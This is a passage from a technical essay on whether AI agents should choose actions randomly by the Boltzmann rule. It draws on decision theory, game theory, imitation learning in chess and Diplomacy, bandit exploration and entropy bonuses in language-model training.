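Extreme caution could make the coin flip sensible. Suppose a person has two ways of valuing the options. By one, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, and by the other, the values are reversed. If the person judges every choice by its worse valuation, A and B are each worth 0, but a coin flip between them has an expected value of 0.5. An agent this cautious would have a reason to randomise, but its designer would first have to justify the caution on grounds other than the fact that people flip coins.

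Deliberate randomisation also fits the Boltzmann rule poorly. In the 2015 experiment, people varied their answers almost exclusively when neither lottery was clearly better, and differences in expected utility predicted little of the variation. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) repeated the design with 109 students and different lotteries. When the students knew a question was being repeated, they varied their choices in 27% of cases for hard questions and 20% for easy ones. The variation depended on features such as the chance of winning nothing or the top prize, and not on differences in expected value, although only differences in reward should matter under the Boltzmann rule. These experiments mostly used lotteries, so people may randomise differently in other choices.

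### Noise as the price of thinking

A stronger argument is that mistakes can be worth making when avoiding them takes too much effort. Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power. If the randomness in a person's choices is the best response to those limits, it is not just a defect.

Ortega and Braun turned this idea into a derivation of the Boltzmann rule in 2013, which Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise. The agent starts out indifferent among its n actions. It can spend effort to favour the better ones, and the cost grows with the KL divergence between its final choice probabilities and the uniform distribution it started from. If each unit of divergence costs 1/β, the agent maximises

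average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from uniform.

The divergence from uniform is log n minus the entropy of the choice probabilities, so this objective is, apart from a constant, the familiar reward plus an entropy bonus. The Boltzmann rule is again the only solution, but the bonus now represents effort saved.

For options worth 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average reward | Cost of thinking | Reward after cost |
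|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best option | 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| All three equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This derivation gives an agent a reason to follow the rule if its thinking carries a penalty of this form, it starts out indifferent among the actions, and it has not yet done the thinking. Many programs that use the Boltzmann rule do not meet the last condition. They estimate the value of every action, exponentiate all the values and then draw a random number. By then the estimating is done, and choosing an action with a lower estimate saves none of that work. Choosing the action with the highest estimate would take slightly less computation, since the program could skip the exponentials and the random draw.

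Thinking also takes some agents less effort than others. If it takes a machine a tenth of the effort it takes a person, a person with β = 1 corresponds to a machine with β = 10, which almost always takes the best of the three options. So even if a person's noise is optimal for that person, a machine should not copy the person's β.

Rational inattention, a theory from economics, puts the cost on acquiring information. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent can pay for a hint about which one. The hint costs the amount by which it is expected to reduce the entropy of the agent's beliefs. A perfect hint would cost log 2, or 0.69, leaving 0.31. The best hint to buy is right 73% of the time. It costs 0.11 and leaves 0.62 on average.

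An observer who knows where the prize is will see the agent pick the right box 73% of the time, as the Boltzmann rule predicts at β = 1. But the agent buys an imperfect hint and always picks the box the hint favours. If it applied the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 to its beliefs after the hint, it would follow the hint only 61% of the time and find the prize 55% of the time. In this theory, the noise comes from the imperfect information, so an agent that also randomises its choice makes extra mistakes without saving anything.

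Cundy and Filan use the argument about the effort of thinking to support a model of people. They say it gives the Boltzmann-rational human "a certain theoretical justification", and they extend the model to people who plan by combining familiar skills. In one example, someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi without considering a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. Cundy and Filan do not want a machine to infer that this person likes sitting in taxis. A machine that identified the mistake could suggest the bicycle.

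A machine may share other limits with people, such as limited memory, but a designer would have to show that the particular machine has them.

### Acting among people

An agent that works with people may have to behave in ways they expect, so being predictable can be very valuable. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow human conventions instead of inventing its own solution.

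Following a convention is different from copying how often people follow it. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor will pass smoothly if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If 90% of people keep right, an agent that always keeps right will pass smoothly 90% of the time, while an agent that keeps right only 90% of the time will pass smoothly 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agent should therefore learn how people behave and then choose the best response.

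Researchers have applied this approach to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and often need each other's help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must coordinate through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, learned by playing against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself.

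Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, which maximises reward with a penalty of strength λ for departing from a human-like policy learned by imitating recorded games. For a single choice with known rewards, this gives the formula for staying near a reference policy, with the human-like policy as the reference and β = 1/λ.

Suppose people play move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, although B is worth one unit more. The formula gives B a probability of 40% when λ = 1 and more than 99.9% when λ = 0.1.

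*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used different values of λ for predicting people and for acting. Its agent, Diplodocus, planned on the assumption that players' λ varied, including high values that keep play close to the human policy, but chose its own moves with a low λ. The paper explains that piKL is meant to model human behaviour, but that the best policy for working with people should be closer to a best response to that behaviour.

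Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the lower λ, but it shows that a program can rely on a noisy model of people and succeed without being equally noisy itself.

The need to coordinate is therefore a reason for an agent to stay near human behaviour when people's responses affect its reward. This reason does not apply to an agent that sorts files alone. Even in Diplomacy, the agent stays near what people do, whereas the plain Boltzmann rule would keep it near a uniform choice among the listed moves, which no player expects.

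### Taking the noise out

In several experiments, a program that learned to imitate people and then removed the noise from their choices did better than they did. If the noise were valuable, removing it should have made the program do worse.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language-model-style programs on records of online chess games. Each program learned only to predict the next symbol in a record. The training games came only from players rated up to 1000 for one program, up to 1300 for another and up to 1500 for a third. Higher ratings mean better players.

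The researchers then varied the temperature at which the programs chose moves. At temperature 1, a program plays each move about as often as it predicts a person would. Near zero, it almost always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. At temperature 0.001, the program trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

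Zhang and colleagues also prove that lowering the temperature is necessary for outperforming the best player in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied each example. An exact imitator's policy is then a mixture of the players' policies, so it can't earn more than the best player.

Low temperature helps because it makes the program favor the move that players choose most often. Suppose that in a position 40% of players find the best move and 10% play each of six blunders. A program that imitates the players exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the best move, because no single blunder is as common.

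If every player follows the Boltzmann rule with the same rewards and a β above zero, better moves are more common than worse ones, even if β varies between players. A program can therefore find the best move by picking the most common one, without knowing any rewards. The more accurately the rule describes people, the stronger the case for removing their noise in this way.

Most of the benefit in the experiment came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the moves of the program trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the program's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, so avoiding blunders at key moments can matter a lot.

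A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most people share. If 60% of players make the same blunder in a position, the program will make it every time at a temperature near zero, while an exact imitator will make it only 60% of the time. This may be why the program trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000.

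*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of independent mistakes more directly. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. They then trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

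Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always work. Even then, a model can do better than any single expert if people write more about what they know than about what they don't.

Imitation also has limits when good play depends on planning. Jacob and colleagues discuss Maia, a family of programs that imitate chess players at different levels. At low temperature, the weakest Maia programs seem to play better than the people they imitate, but the strongest plays clearly worse than the people it imitates, except in very fast games. Adding a search that looked ahead while staying close to human play raised the strongest Maia's accuracy at predicting people's moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. With some settings, the program with search still predicted people better than the original and also won more than 90%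 of games against it. Strong players apparently look ahead to try to find the best move, and a program that does the same can both predict them better and play better.

### When people break a norm

A rule that describes behaviour poorly can still be good advice. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), the psychologist Herrnstein argues that maximising describes people and animals poorly but is still the best available theory of how they should choose.

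One of his examples is a tennis player who can hit either a lob or a passing shot. Both work better when the opponent doesn't expect them, but surprise matters more for the lob. A lob wins the point 90% of the time if it is a complete surprise and 10% if the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40% and 30% of the time. If the share of lobs is x, and the opponent's expectations follow it, then

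success of a lob = 0.9 − 0.8x

success of a passing shot = 0.3 + 0.1x

Most people Herrnstein asked said they would use whichever shot was currently working better. A player who does this ends up at x = 0.67, where both shots are equally successful, and wins 37% of points. The overall success rate, 0.3 + 0.7x − 0.9x², is highest at x = 0.39, where the player wins 44%. The best policy here is a mixture because a shot's value depends on how often the player uses it, so the proof against mixtures doesn't apply. But the player finds the best mixture by maximising over x, and people drift towards a worse one.

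Herrnstein's theory is that people and animals generally behave this way, shifting towards whichever option is currently most rewarding until all the options are equally rewarding. He calls the result the matching law. In one experiment, pigeons that followed it missed out on more than a third of the food they could have earned. This is evidence of how pigeons choose, but the extra food would still have been worth having.

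The matching law and probability matching, which are easily confused, make different predictions in the marble game. Under the matching law, an option's share of choices equals its share of the rewards received. Someone who guesses green 75% of the time gets 90% of their correct guesses from green, so the shares don't match. If this person keeps shifting towards the better option, they end up guessing green every time, as a maximiser would.

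Herrnstein compares rational choice theory to the algebra that George Boole published in 1854 as an account of the laws of thought. Boole's algebra turned out to describe human thinking badly, but it became the basis of digital computers. Herrnstein adds that computers are useful partly because people don't naturally reason this way.

Someone can accept Bobu and colleagues' evidence against the Boltzmann rule as a model of people and still recommend the rule to an agent, because predicting people and advising an agent are separate uses. For the same reason, they can't cite the rule's successes at predicting people as support for that recommendation.

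*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, treats the two roles as separate claims. One is that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and the other is that a rational agent should maximise expected utility. The paper's objection that noise can't account for all the ways people fall short applies to the first claim, and it disputes the second with separate arguments about what rationality requires.

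## When choosing at random is rational, and whether it leads to this rule

An agent that can put a probability on every relevant state of the world gains nothing by randomising, because a mixture of options is never worth more than the best of them. Icard and others look for circumstances in which this argument fails. In each case, anyone who recommends the Boltzmann rule must show both that the agent should randomise and that the best probabilities are exponential in reward.

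### A dispute about noise

In the 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if adding randomness improves a method, the method must have been doing worse than chance somewhere, and anyone who knows where can fix it without randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed, and *The Power of Noise*, an essay about their debate, mostly sides with Aaronson.

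The essay accepts the Bayesian argument, as Aaronson does, but says that people often have no probability distribution over situations, or would be unwise to rely on one. A programmer who writes a sorting routine can't foresee what lists other people will give it. Randomised quicksort, which splits a list around an item picked at random, is fast on average for every list, so the programmer doesn't have to check what kind of lists it will get.

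Another of the essay's examples is a trade. A seller values an item at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000, but the buyer has only $500. They can still trade if the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the item, which leaves each of them $50 better off on average. The lottery is useful because the buyer can't afford any price the seller would accept for a certain sale. Which probabilities work depends on the payment and on how much each side values the item. For a payment of $450, both sides gain on average if the chance is between 45% and 56%.

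The essay also cites an open question in complexity theory, which is whether every problem that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly and almost always correctly also has a fast deterministic algorithm. Icard reports that most researchers now believe it does. If they are right, these problems give no deep reason to randomise, although the deterministic algorithm may be hard to find.

Icard offers a principle that both sides could accept: an agent with no more time to think should take the best option it has found, even if that option involves randomising. A footballer about to take a penalty may be unable to work out which way the goalkeeper will dive, but the goalkeeper at least can't predict a random kick. More thought might have produced a better option, but the kicker has no time left for it. An engineer can defend the Boltzmann rule in the same way if it is the best method available,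 but has to compare it with other methods to show this, because the principle doesn't favour any particular formula.

### An agent that cannot remember

Icard's other argument for randomising applies even to an agent that can think for as long as it likes. Suppose the agent watches someone repeatedly toss a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and has to keep guessing which. The two are equally likely at the start. The agent remembers only its current guess, so it can't count the tails as an agent with a good memory would.

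The best deterministic agent of this kind guesses 99% until it sees a tail, and guesses 90% from then on. After 100 tosses it is right 68% of the time. But a 99% coin also lands tails eventually, so after 500 tosses the agent does hardly better than chance. It does better if it switches back to 99% with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees a head. It is then right at least 77% of the time after the first few dozen tosses, however long it watches. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved around 1970 that this is the best such an agent can do.

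The agent switches at random because it doesn't have enough memory to keep a count of heads. The 3% depends on how often each coin lands tails. Doubling the reward for a correct guess wouldn't change it, but would change the probabilities given by the Boltzmann rule at a fixed β.

Memory can matter for actions too. In another of Icard's examples, a driver will pass 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching. A ticket costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. A driver who can keep count should stop 32 times and drive through 3 times, at an expected cost of 27.1. For a driver who can't keep count, always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs an expected 71. Driving through at random a tenth of the time has an expected cost of 27.4, only slightly more than the best plan for a driver who can keep count.

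Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, discusses a well-known case of the same kind, which makes it easy to test the Boltzmann rule. A forgetful professor has to drive past one barn and turn after the second. The barns look alike, and the professor can't remember whether this is the first or the second. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early is worth 0 and missing the turn is worth 1. If the professor turns with probability p at each barn, the expected value is

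3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 1.125. Always turning is worth 0 and never turning is worth 1, so the professor should randomise.

Zollman worries that the professor won't want to follow this plan. On reaching a barn, the professor should think there is a 3/7 chance that it is the second one, so turning is worth 3 × 3/7 = 9/7. Zollman says this is more than keeping to the plan is worth, but the two are equal given the same beliefs. The plan is worth 9/8 at the first barn and 3/2 at the second, so its expected value is 4/7 × 9/8 + 3/7 × 3/2 = 9/7, and the professor has no reason to abandon it.

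Driving on at this barn and following the plan afterwards is also worth 9/7. The Boltzmann rule gives equally good options equal probabilities, so at any β a professor using it would turn half the time. A professor who did this at every barn would average 1, no better than never turning.

This difficulty arises whenever the best policy is a mixture. If one option in the mixture were better than another, the agent could gain by choosing it more often, so all the options it uses must be equally good at the margin. The best probabilities therefore can't come from differences in value. Pitis notes that random policies can beat deterministic ones whenever an agent sees too little of its situation and reacts only to what it currently sees. This is a good reason for such an agent to randomise, but it doesn't support the exponential formula.

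### Opponents and predictors

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann wins Bob's coin if both show the same side, and Bob wins Ann's if they differ. If Bob can work out that Ann favours heads, he will always show tails. Zollman uses this game to explain mixed strategies, in which players choose with set probabilities. When both players show heads half the time, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

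If Bob has to pay Ann three coins instead of one when both show heads, Ann shows heads only a third of the time in equilibrium, even though matching on heads now wins her more. This is because Bob now has more to lose by showing heads. Her strategy earns her a third of a coin on average whatever Bob does. If a passer-by paid the two extra coins, so that Bob still lost only one, Ann would go back to showing heads half the time. Ann's prizes are the same in both versions, so her equilibrium probabilities depend on Bob's payoffs and not on hers.

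When Bob pays the extra coins, heads and tails are equally good for Ann in equilibrium. If she applied the Boltzmann rule to these values, she would show each side half the time, and Bob could reduce her average winnings to zero by always showing tails.

Players may have good reason to protect themselves in this way. Zollman describes how the professional poker player Annie Duke prepared for a match against Erik Seidel, who knew her play well. Whenever she changed her strategy, Seidel adapted faster. She eventually chose a strategy that limited how much he could exploit her, and won.

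Even in poker, a player doesn't always need to randomise. In Zollman's simplified version of a game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949, one player's card is face up and the other's is hidden. Each card has a number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Both players put in $1, and the player with the hidden card may then bet $2. If the visible card is 0.5, this player should bet on every winning card and bluff on half of the losing ones, for example by bluffing whenever the hidden card is below 0.25. The opponent can't see the card, so the bluffs are as hard to predict as if the player had tossed a coin.

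The economist John Harsanyi later proved a similar result for most games. If each player has small private reasons to prefer one move over another, they can all follow deterministic rules and still look random to each other. Zollman concludes that the benefit comes from the opponent's uncertainty, and that players need to be uncertain about their own moves only if they have no other way to be unpredictable.

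The same is true of a predictor. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, someone has to go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death waits in whichever city a perfect predictor expects them to choose. Either choice is fatal if the predictor foresees it, but tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee gives an even chance of survival. The coin helps only because it hides the decision, and Zollman points out that any other way of hiding it would work as well.

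### Beliefs too vague for one number

The Bayesian argument also fails if an agent can't settle on a single probability. Zollman's example is a traveller choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer, safer one. The traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. One rule for such cases is to choose the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest.

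Suppose the short trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one. The long trip is worth 0.8 with a delay and 0.3 without one, because the traveller will then regret not taking the short trip.

| Choice | Expected value if the chance of delay is 20% | Expected value if it is 70% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long trip | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Short trip with probability 1/3, otherwise long | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

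By this rule, the mixture is better than either trip. It is a hedge, since its expected value is the same whatever the true chance of a delay.

But the hedge disappears once the traveller knows which trip the random draw selected. If it is the short one, the worst case is now 0.30, and the traveller would rather have the long trip or draw again. Zollman finds this problem in several theories that recommend randomising. An agent that strictly prefers a mixture to the options in it would rather not find out which one it will get. The agent can avoid this problem by committing to the result in advance, but then it has to stick with a choice that is now inferior by its own rule.

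The probability of 1/3 comes from balancing the good and bad cases, not from an exponential. If the traveller learned that the chance of a delay was at most 45%, the short trip would be better over the whole range, and the traveller should take it every time. The Boltzmann rule would still sometimes choose the long one. The rule also requires a single expected value for each trip, and a traveller who has those values no longer has this reason to randomise.

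Other theories change how an agent treats risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent may give good outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Zollman describes a risk-seeking agent choosing between two gambles that would be worth 1.38 and 1.80 to it. The agent does best by choosing at random, with a probability of about 0.517 of taking the first gamble and the rest on the second. This mixture is worth 2.42 to the agent. It gives the worse gamble slightly more than half the probability, which the Boltzmann rule never does.

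### Learning against an adversary

An exponential formula does arise when an agent chooses repeatedly and an adversary sets the losses. Suppose there are 10 options and 1,000 rounds, and each option has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The agent sees all of a round's losses after choosing. Its regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single option.

If the agent is deterministic, an adversary who knows its method can predict each choice and give that option a loss of 1 and all the others 0. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent loses 1,000. These losses are spread over 10 options, so at least one option has a total loss of no more than 100. The agent's regret is therefore at least 900.

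An agent can do much better with exponential weights, a method also known as Hedge. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on learning in changing environments, states the rule and its guarantee. In each round,

probability of option a = exp(−η × total past loss of a) ÷ (the sum of exp(−η × total past loss) over all options).

The number η is the learning rate. For K options and T rounds, the expected regret is at most

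(log K)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the sum at the bottom of the formula, here called W, from round to round.

1. W starts at K, because every option has a total loss of zero. At the end, it is at least exp(−η × total loss of the best option), since that is one of its terms.
2. In each round, log W falls by at least η × the agent's expected loss − η²/8. This follows from a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.
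3. Over all T rounds, log W therefore falls by at least η × the agent's total expected loss − η²T/8. By step 1, it falls by at most log K + η × the best option's total loss. Combining the two and dividing by η gives the bound.

The bound is lowest when η = √(8 log K / T), where it equals √((T/2) log K). In the example, that is about 34, or 0.034 per round. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a simpler argument to prove a looser bound of about 68. Both figures are far below 900, and the guarantee holds for every sequence of losses, provided the adversary can't foresee the agent's random draws.

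This is a strong reason to randomise, and the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann rule. But its exponential uses an option's total past payoff, while the usual rule uses the expected reward of choosing the option now. Suppose one option does better than another by 0.1 per round on average, and η is 0.136, the best value for 1,000 rounds. The odds in favour of the better option are then 3.9 to 1 after 100 rounds and about 780,000 to 1 after 1,000. An agent that applied the Boltzmann rule to average payoffs with a fixed β would keep the same odds throughout.

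The theory also gives a best learning rate, whereas Pitis's axioms do not fix the value of β. This rate depends on the number of options, the number of rounds and the range of the losses. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025), which studies bidders who learn from past auctions, restates the bound for losses between 0 and L, with ηL²T/8 as its second term. If the losses can be ten times as large, the best rate is a tenth as large.

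Other methods work as well as the exponential formula. An agent can add random numbers to the options' past totals and choose the option with the highest new total, and several kinds of random number give guarantees of the same order. With Gumbel-distributed numbers, this method is the same as exponential weights. An agent that already knows what each option is worth and faces no adversary needs none of these methods.

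### Exploring options of unknown value

An agent may also need to try options because it doesn't know how good they are. Icard points out that a Bayesian agent could, in principle, work out the best sequence of trials in advance without randomising. This calculation usually takes far too long, so engineers use simpler methods.

In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what the agent knows. To do this, it draws one possible value for each option from its beliefs and takes the option with the highest drawn value.

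Suppose a diner will visit a restaurant ten times. Dish A is worth 0.5. Dish B is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and one taste will show which. At first, each dish has a 50% chance of being better, so under Thompson sampling the diner picks between them at random. After tasting B, the diner knows which dish is better and always orders it.

| Method | Expected total over ten visits |
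|---|---|
| Try B first, then order the better dish | 7.25 |
| Thompson sampling | 7.00 |
| Boltzmann rule on current averages, β = 10 | 6.97 |
| Boltzmann rule on current averages, β = 1 | 5.49 |
| Always order A | 5.00 |

The best plan is deterministic, and Thompson sampling does almost as well. The Boltzmann rule at β = 1 does much worse because the diner keeps ordering the inferior dish after there is nothing left to learn. Raising β nearly removes this loss in this example, but if A were worth 0.6 instead, a diner with β = 10 would have only a 27% chance of trying B on each visit until first tasting it. With Thompson sampling, the chance would still be 50%.

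Thompson sampling and the Boltzmann rule also respond differently to a new option. If the restaurant adds dish C, known to be worth 0.6, A can't be the best dish. Before any tasting, Thompson sampling lowers the probability of choosing A from one half to zero, but leaves B at one half. The odds of A over B have changed because of a third dish, so Thompson sampling violates IIA. The Boltzmann rule keeps those odds at 1 to 1, since A and B have the same average value.

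The violation makes sense here because, with C on the menu, the diner has no reason to order A, but B might still be better than both. The Boltzmann rule can't take this into account, because it depends only on each dish's average value, not on how much the diner could learn by trying it. The need to explore is a reason to try uncertain options, which the rule doesn't pick out.

### Noise in training and noise in use

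Adding noise while an agent is learning and removing it afterwards is fairly common practice, according to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024). The developers of soft actor-critic, for example, removed the noise for their final tests. The 2024 paper shows that the amount of noise sets a trade-off between how much data the agent needs and how well the resulting deterministic policy performs. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that must also stay within set limits, and gives conditions under which training with noise and then removing it leads to the best deterministic policy within those limits.

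Evidence that noise helps during training does not show that a trained agent should act randomly. To show that, researchers would have to find that the trained agent does worse when they remove the noise.

The study in which soft actor-critic learned to choose a hopeless state also helps to explain why entropy can be useful in training. Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic and PPO with five random seeds each. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, the entropy bonus made soft actor-critic favour leaning forward, which was risky but later led to higher rewards. At that stage of training, the ordinary value estimates were higher for more stable poses. The bonus seems to have helped because it steered the agent away from acting on estimates that were still wrong, so an agent with accurate estimates would not need it.

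*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of training methods, notes that researchers have obtained strong results for language models both with and without entropy bonuses, and suggests that the usefulness of these bonuses depends heavily on context.

On the positive side, *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to solve maths problems by giving each answer a target probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(β × reward), with β = 15. On six sets of maths problems, with 16 answers per problem, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. PPO did better than FlowRL on two of the six sets. FlowRL's solutions had nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's.

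The target in Zhu and colleagues' method maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the method is closer to maximising reward than their description of it as an alternative suggests. The target also gives wrong answers almost no probability. The method rescales the rewards for each question, so that if half the answers are right, right answers get 1 and wrong ones get −1. At β = 15, the target then multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The remaining variety is among right answers, so it doesn't lower the reward.

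Zhu and colleagues tested every method at a temperature of 0.6, where a model's choices are less random than at temperature 1. Their tests therefore don't show that the trained models should act as randomly as they did in training.

Later work raises doubts about whether FlowRL succeeds because it matches the exponential target accurately. To match this target, FlowRL needs the sum at the bottom of the formula, which it estimates with a small neural network because there are too many possible answers to list. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced this estimate with random numbers, and average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network also made training unstable. They kept the exponential target but calculated the sum from the answers the model had already produced. On the programming contest site Codeforces, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating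 of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL. The formula can therefore be a useful training target, but much of the gain over PPO and GRPO may come from other parts of the method.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, found that an ordinary entropy bonus can make a language model much less accurate. They trained a small model with PPO and varied the size of the bonus and the maximum length of an answer. On competition maths problems, a mild bonus helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time). With a limit of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus they tried made the model worse. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the largest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens, and from 64.1% to about zero with a limit of 512.

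They attribute this to the number of options. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, nearly all of which would be wrong at any given point. The bonus gives each wrong token a little more probability, which adds up across the vocabulary. If the model has a 0.1% chance of picking a ruinous token at each step, 97% of 32-token answers avoid one, but only 60% of 512-token answers and fewer than 2% of 4,096-token answers do. Huang and colleagues got better results by rewarding entropy only among the most plausible tokens, such as the top two.

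*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem. An entropy bonus can push a model towards choosing tokens uniformly at random, and its effect becomes more sensitive to the size of the bonus as answers get longer.

*SAGE* (2026) identifies another limitation. Suppose developers reward entropy with weight α and penalise departures from a reference policy with weight κ. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

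(reference probability)^(κ/(α + κ)) × exp(reward/(α + κ)).

Increasing α flattens the whole distribution, but it doesn't direct the model towards answers it has rarely tried or could learn most from. The Boltzmann rule had the same weakness in the restaurant example.

Some models learn better when training penalises entropy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes training a model to imitate correct solutions to school maths problems while penalising it for spreading its probabilities widely. The researchers then tested the model by always taking its most likely next token. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the penalty raised accuracy by as much as 9 percentage points. When it gave only the final answer, mild penalties made little difference and the strongest one cut accuracy from 11.2% to 5.6%.

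## An agent unsure of its own objective

An agent that is unsure of its objective can't just take the option with the highest reward, because it doesn't know which option that is. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that most problems to which people might apply reinforcement learning involve this uncertainty, since the reward a designer writes down expresses only an imperfect belief about the real goal. They prove that in one such situation an agent should choose at random, with probabilities given by a Boltzmann policy. Their theorem is probably the strongest case for acting by the rule, because it derives the best probabilities from a definite task.

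### A cookie in one of two jars

Suppose someone has hidden a cookie in one of two jars, where it stays until the agent finds it. The agent opens one jar per try and aims to find the cookie in as few tries as possible. It has a belief about which jar holds the cookie, but it can't learn from its failures, so its probability of opening each jar stays the same from one try to the next.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the cookie is in jar i, and πᵢ the probability that the agent opens that jar. If the cookie is in jar i, each try succeeds with probability πᵢ, so the agent needs 1/πᵢ tries on average. Averaging over the jars gives

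expected tries = p₁/π₁ + p₂/π₂ + … + pₙ/πₙ.

The best probabilities follow in three steps.

1. Raising πᵢ slightly reduces the expected number of tries at a rate of pᵢ/πᵢ².
2. The probabilities must add up to one, so the agent can raise one only by lowering another. At the best policy no such exchange helps, which means that pᵢ/πᵢ² is the same for every jar.
3. Therefore πᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

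With this policy, the expected number of tries is (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √pₙ)². If the two jars have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the square roots are 0.837 and 0.548, so the agent should open the likelier jar 60% of the time.

| Way of choosing | Probability of opening the likelier jar | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| Open the likelier jar, remember the result, then open the other | 1, then 0 | 1.30 |
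| Square-root policy | 0.60 | 1.92 |
| Probability matching | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Both jars equally often | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Always open the likelier jar | 1 | Infinite |

The last figure is infinite because 30% of the time the cookie is in the other jar and the agent never finds it. With n jars, probability matching, the habit that Eysenbach and Levine use to motivate their work, takes n tries on average, the same as ignoring the probabilities.

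Randomness here replaces memory, as it did for Icard's forgetful agents. An agent that can remember a single failure needs only 1.3 tries on average and doesn't have to choose at random. A forgetful agent with a calendar could do just as well by opening the likelier jar on odd days and the other on even days, provided it starts on an odd day.

Eysenbach and Levine admit that the no-memory assumption is strong, but defend it as realistic when failing at one task reveals nothing about the true task. In their own problem, however, every failure reveals that the option just tried was wrong. One of their examples is a physician who prescribes one medicine after another until the patient recovers. A physician who keeps notes would not choose at random between a medicine that has failed and one the patient has never taken.

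### How the square root becomes a Boltzmann policy

At β = 1, an agent following the Boltzmann rule chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(reward). Eysenbach and Levine define the reward of opening jar i as ½ log pᵢ, so that the agent opens it with probability proportional to √pᵢ. The two jars then have rewards of −0.18 and −0.60, and the agent opens them 60% and 40% of the time.

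They extend this to tasks with many steps by treating each whole sequence of actions as an option. If some policy can produce the sequences with square-root probabilities, then some per-step reward makes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning find that policy. When only the final state and action matter, the reward is zero until the last step, where it is half the log probability. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how to find the reward in the general case.

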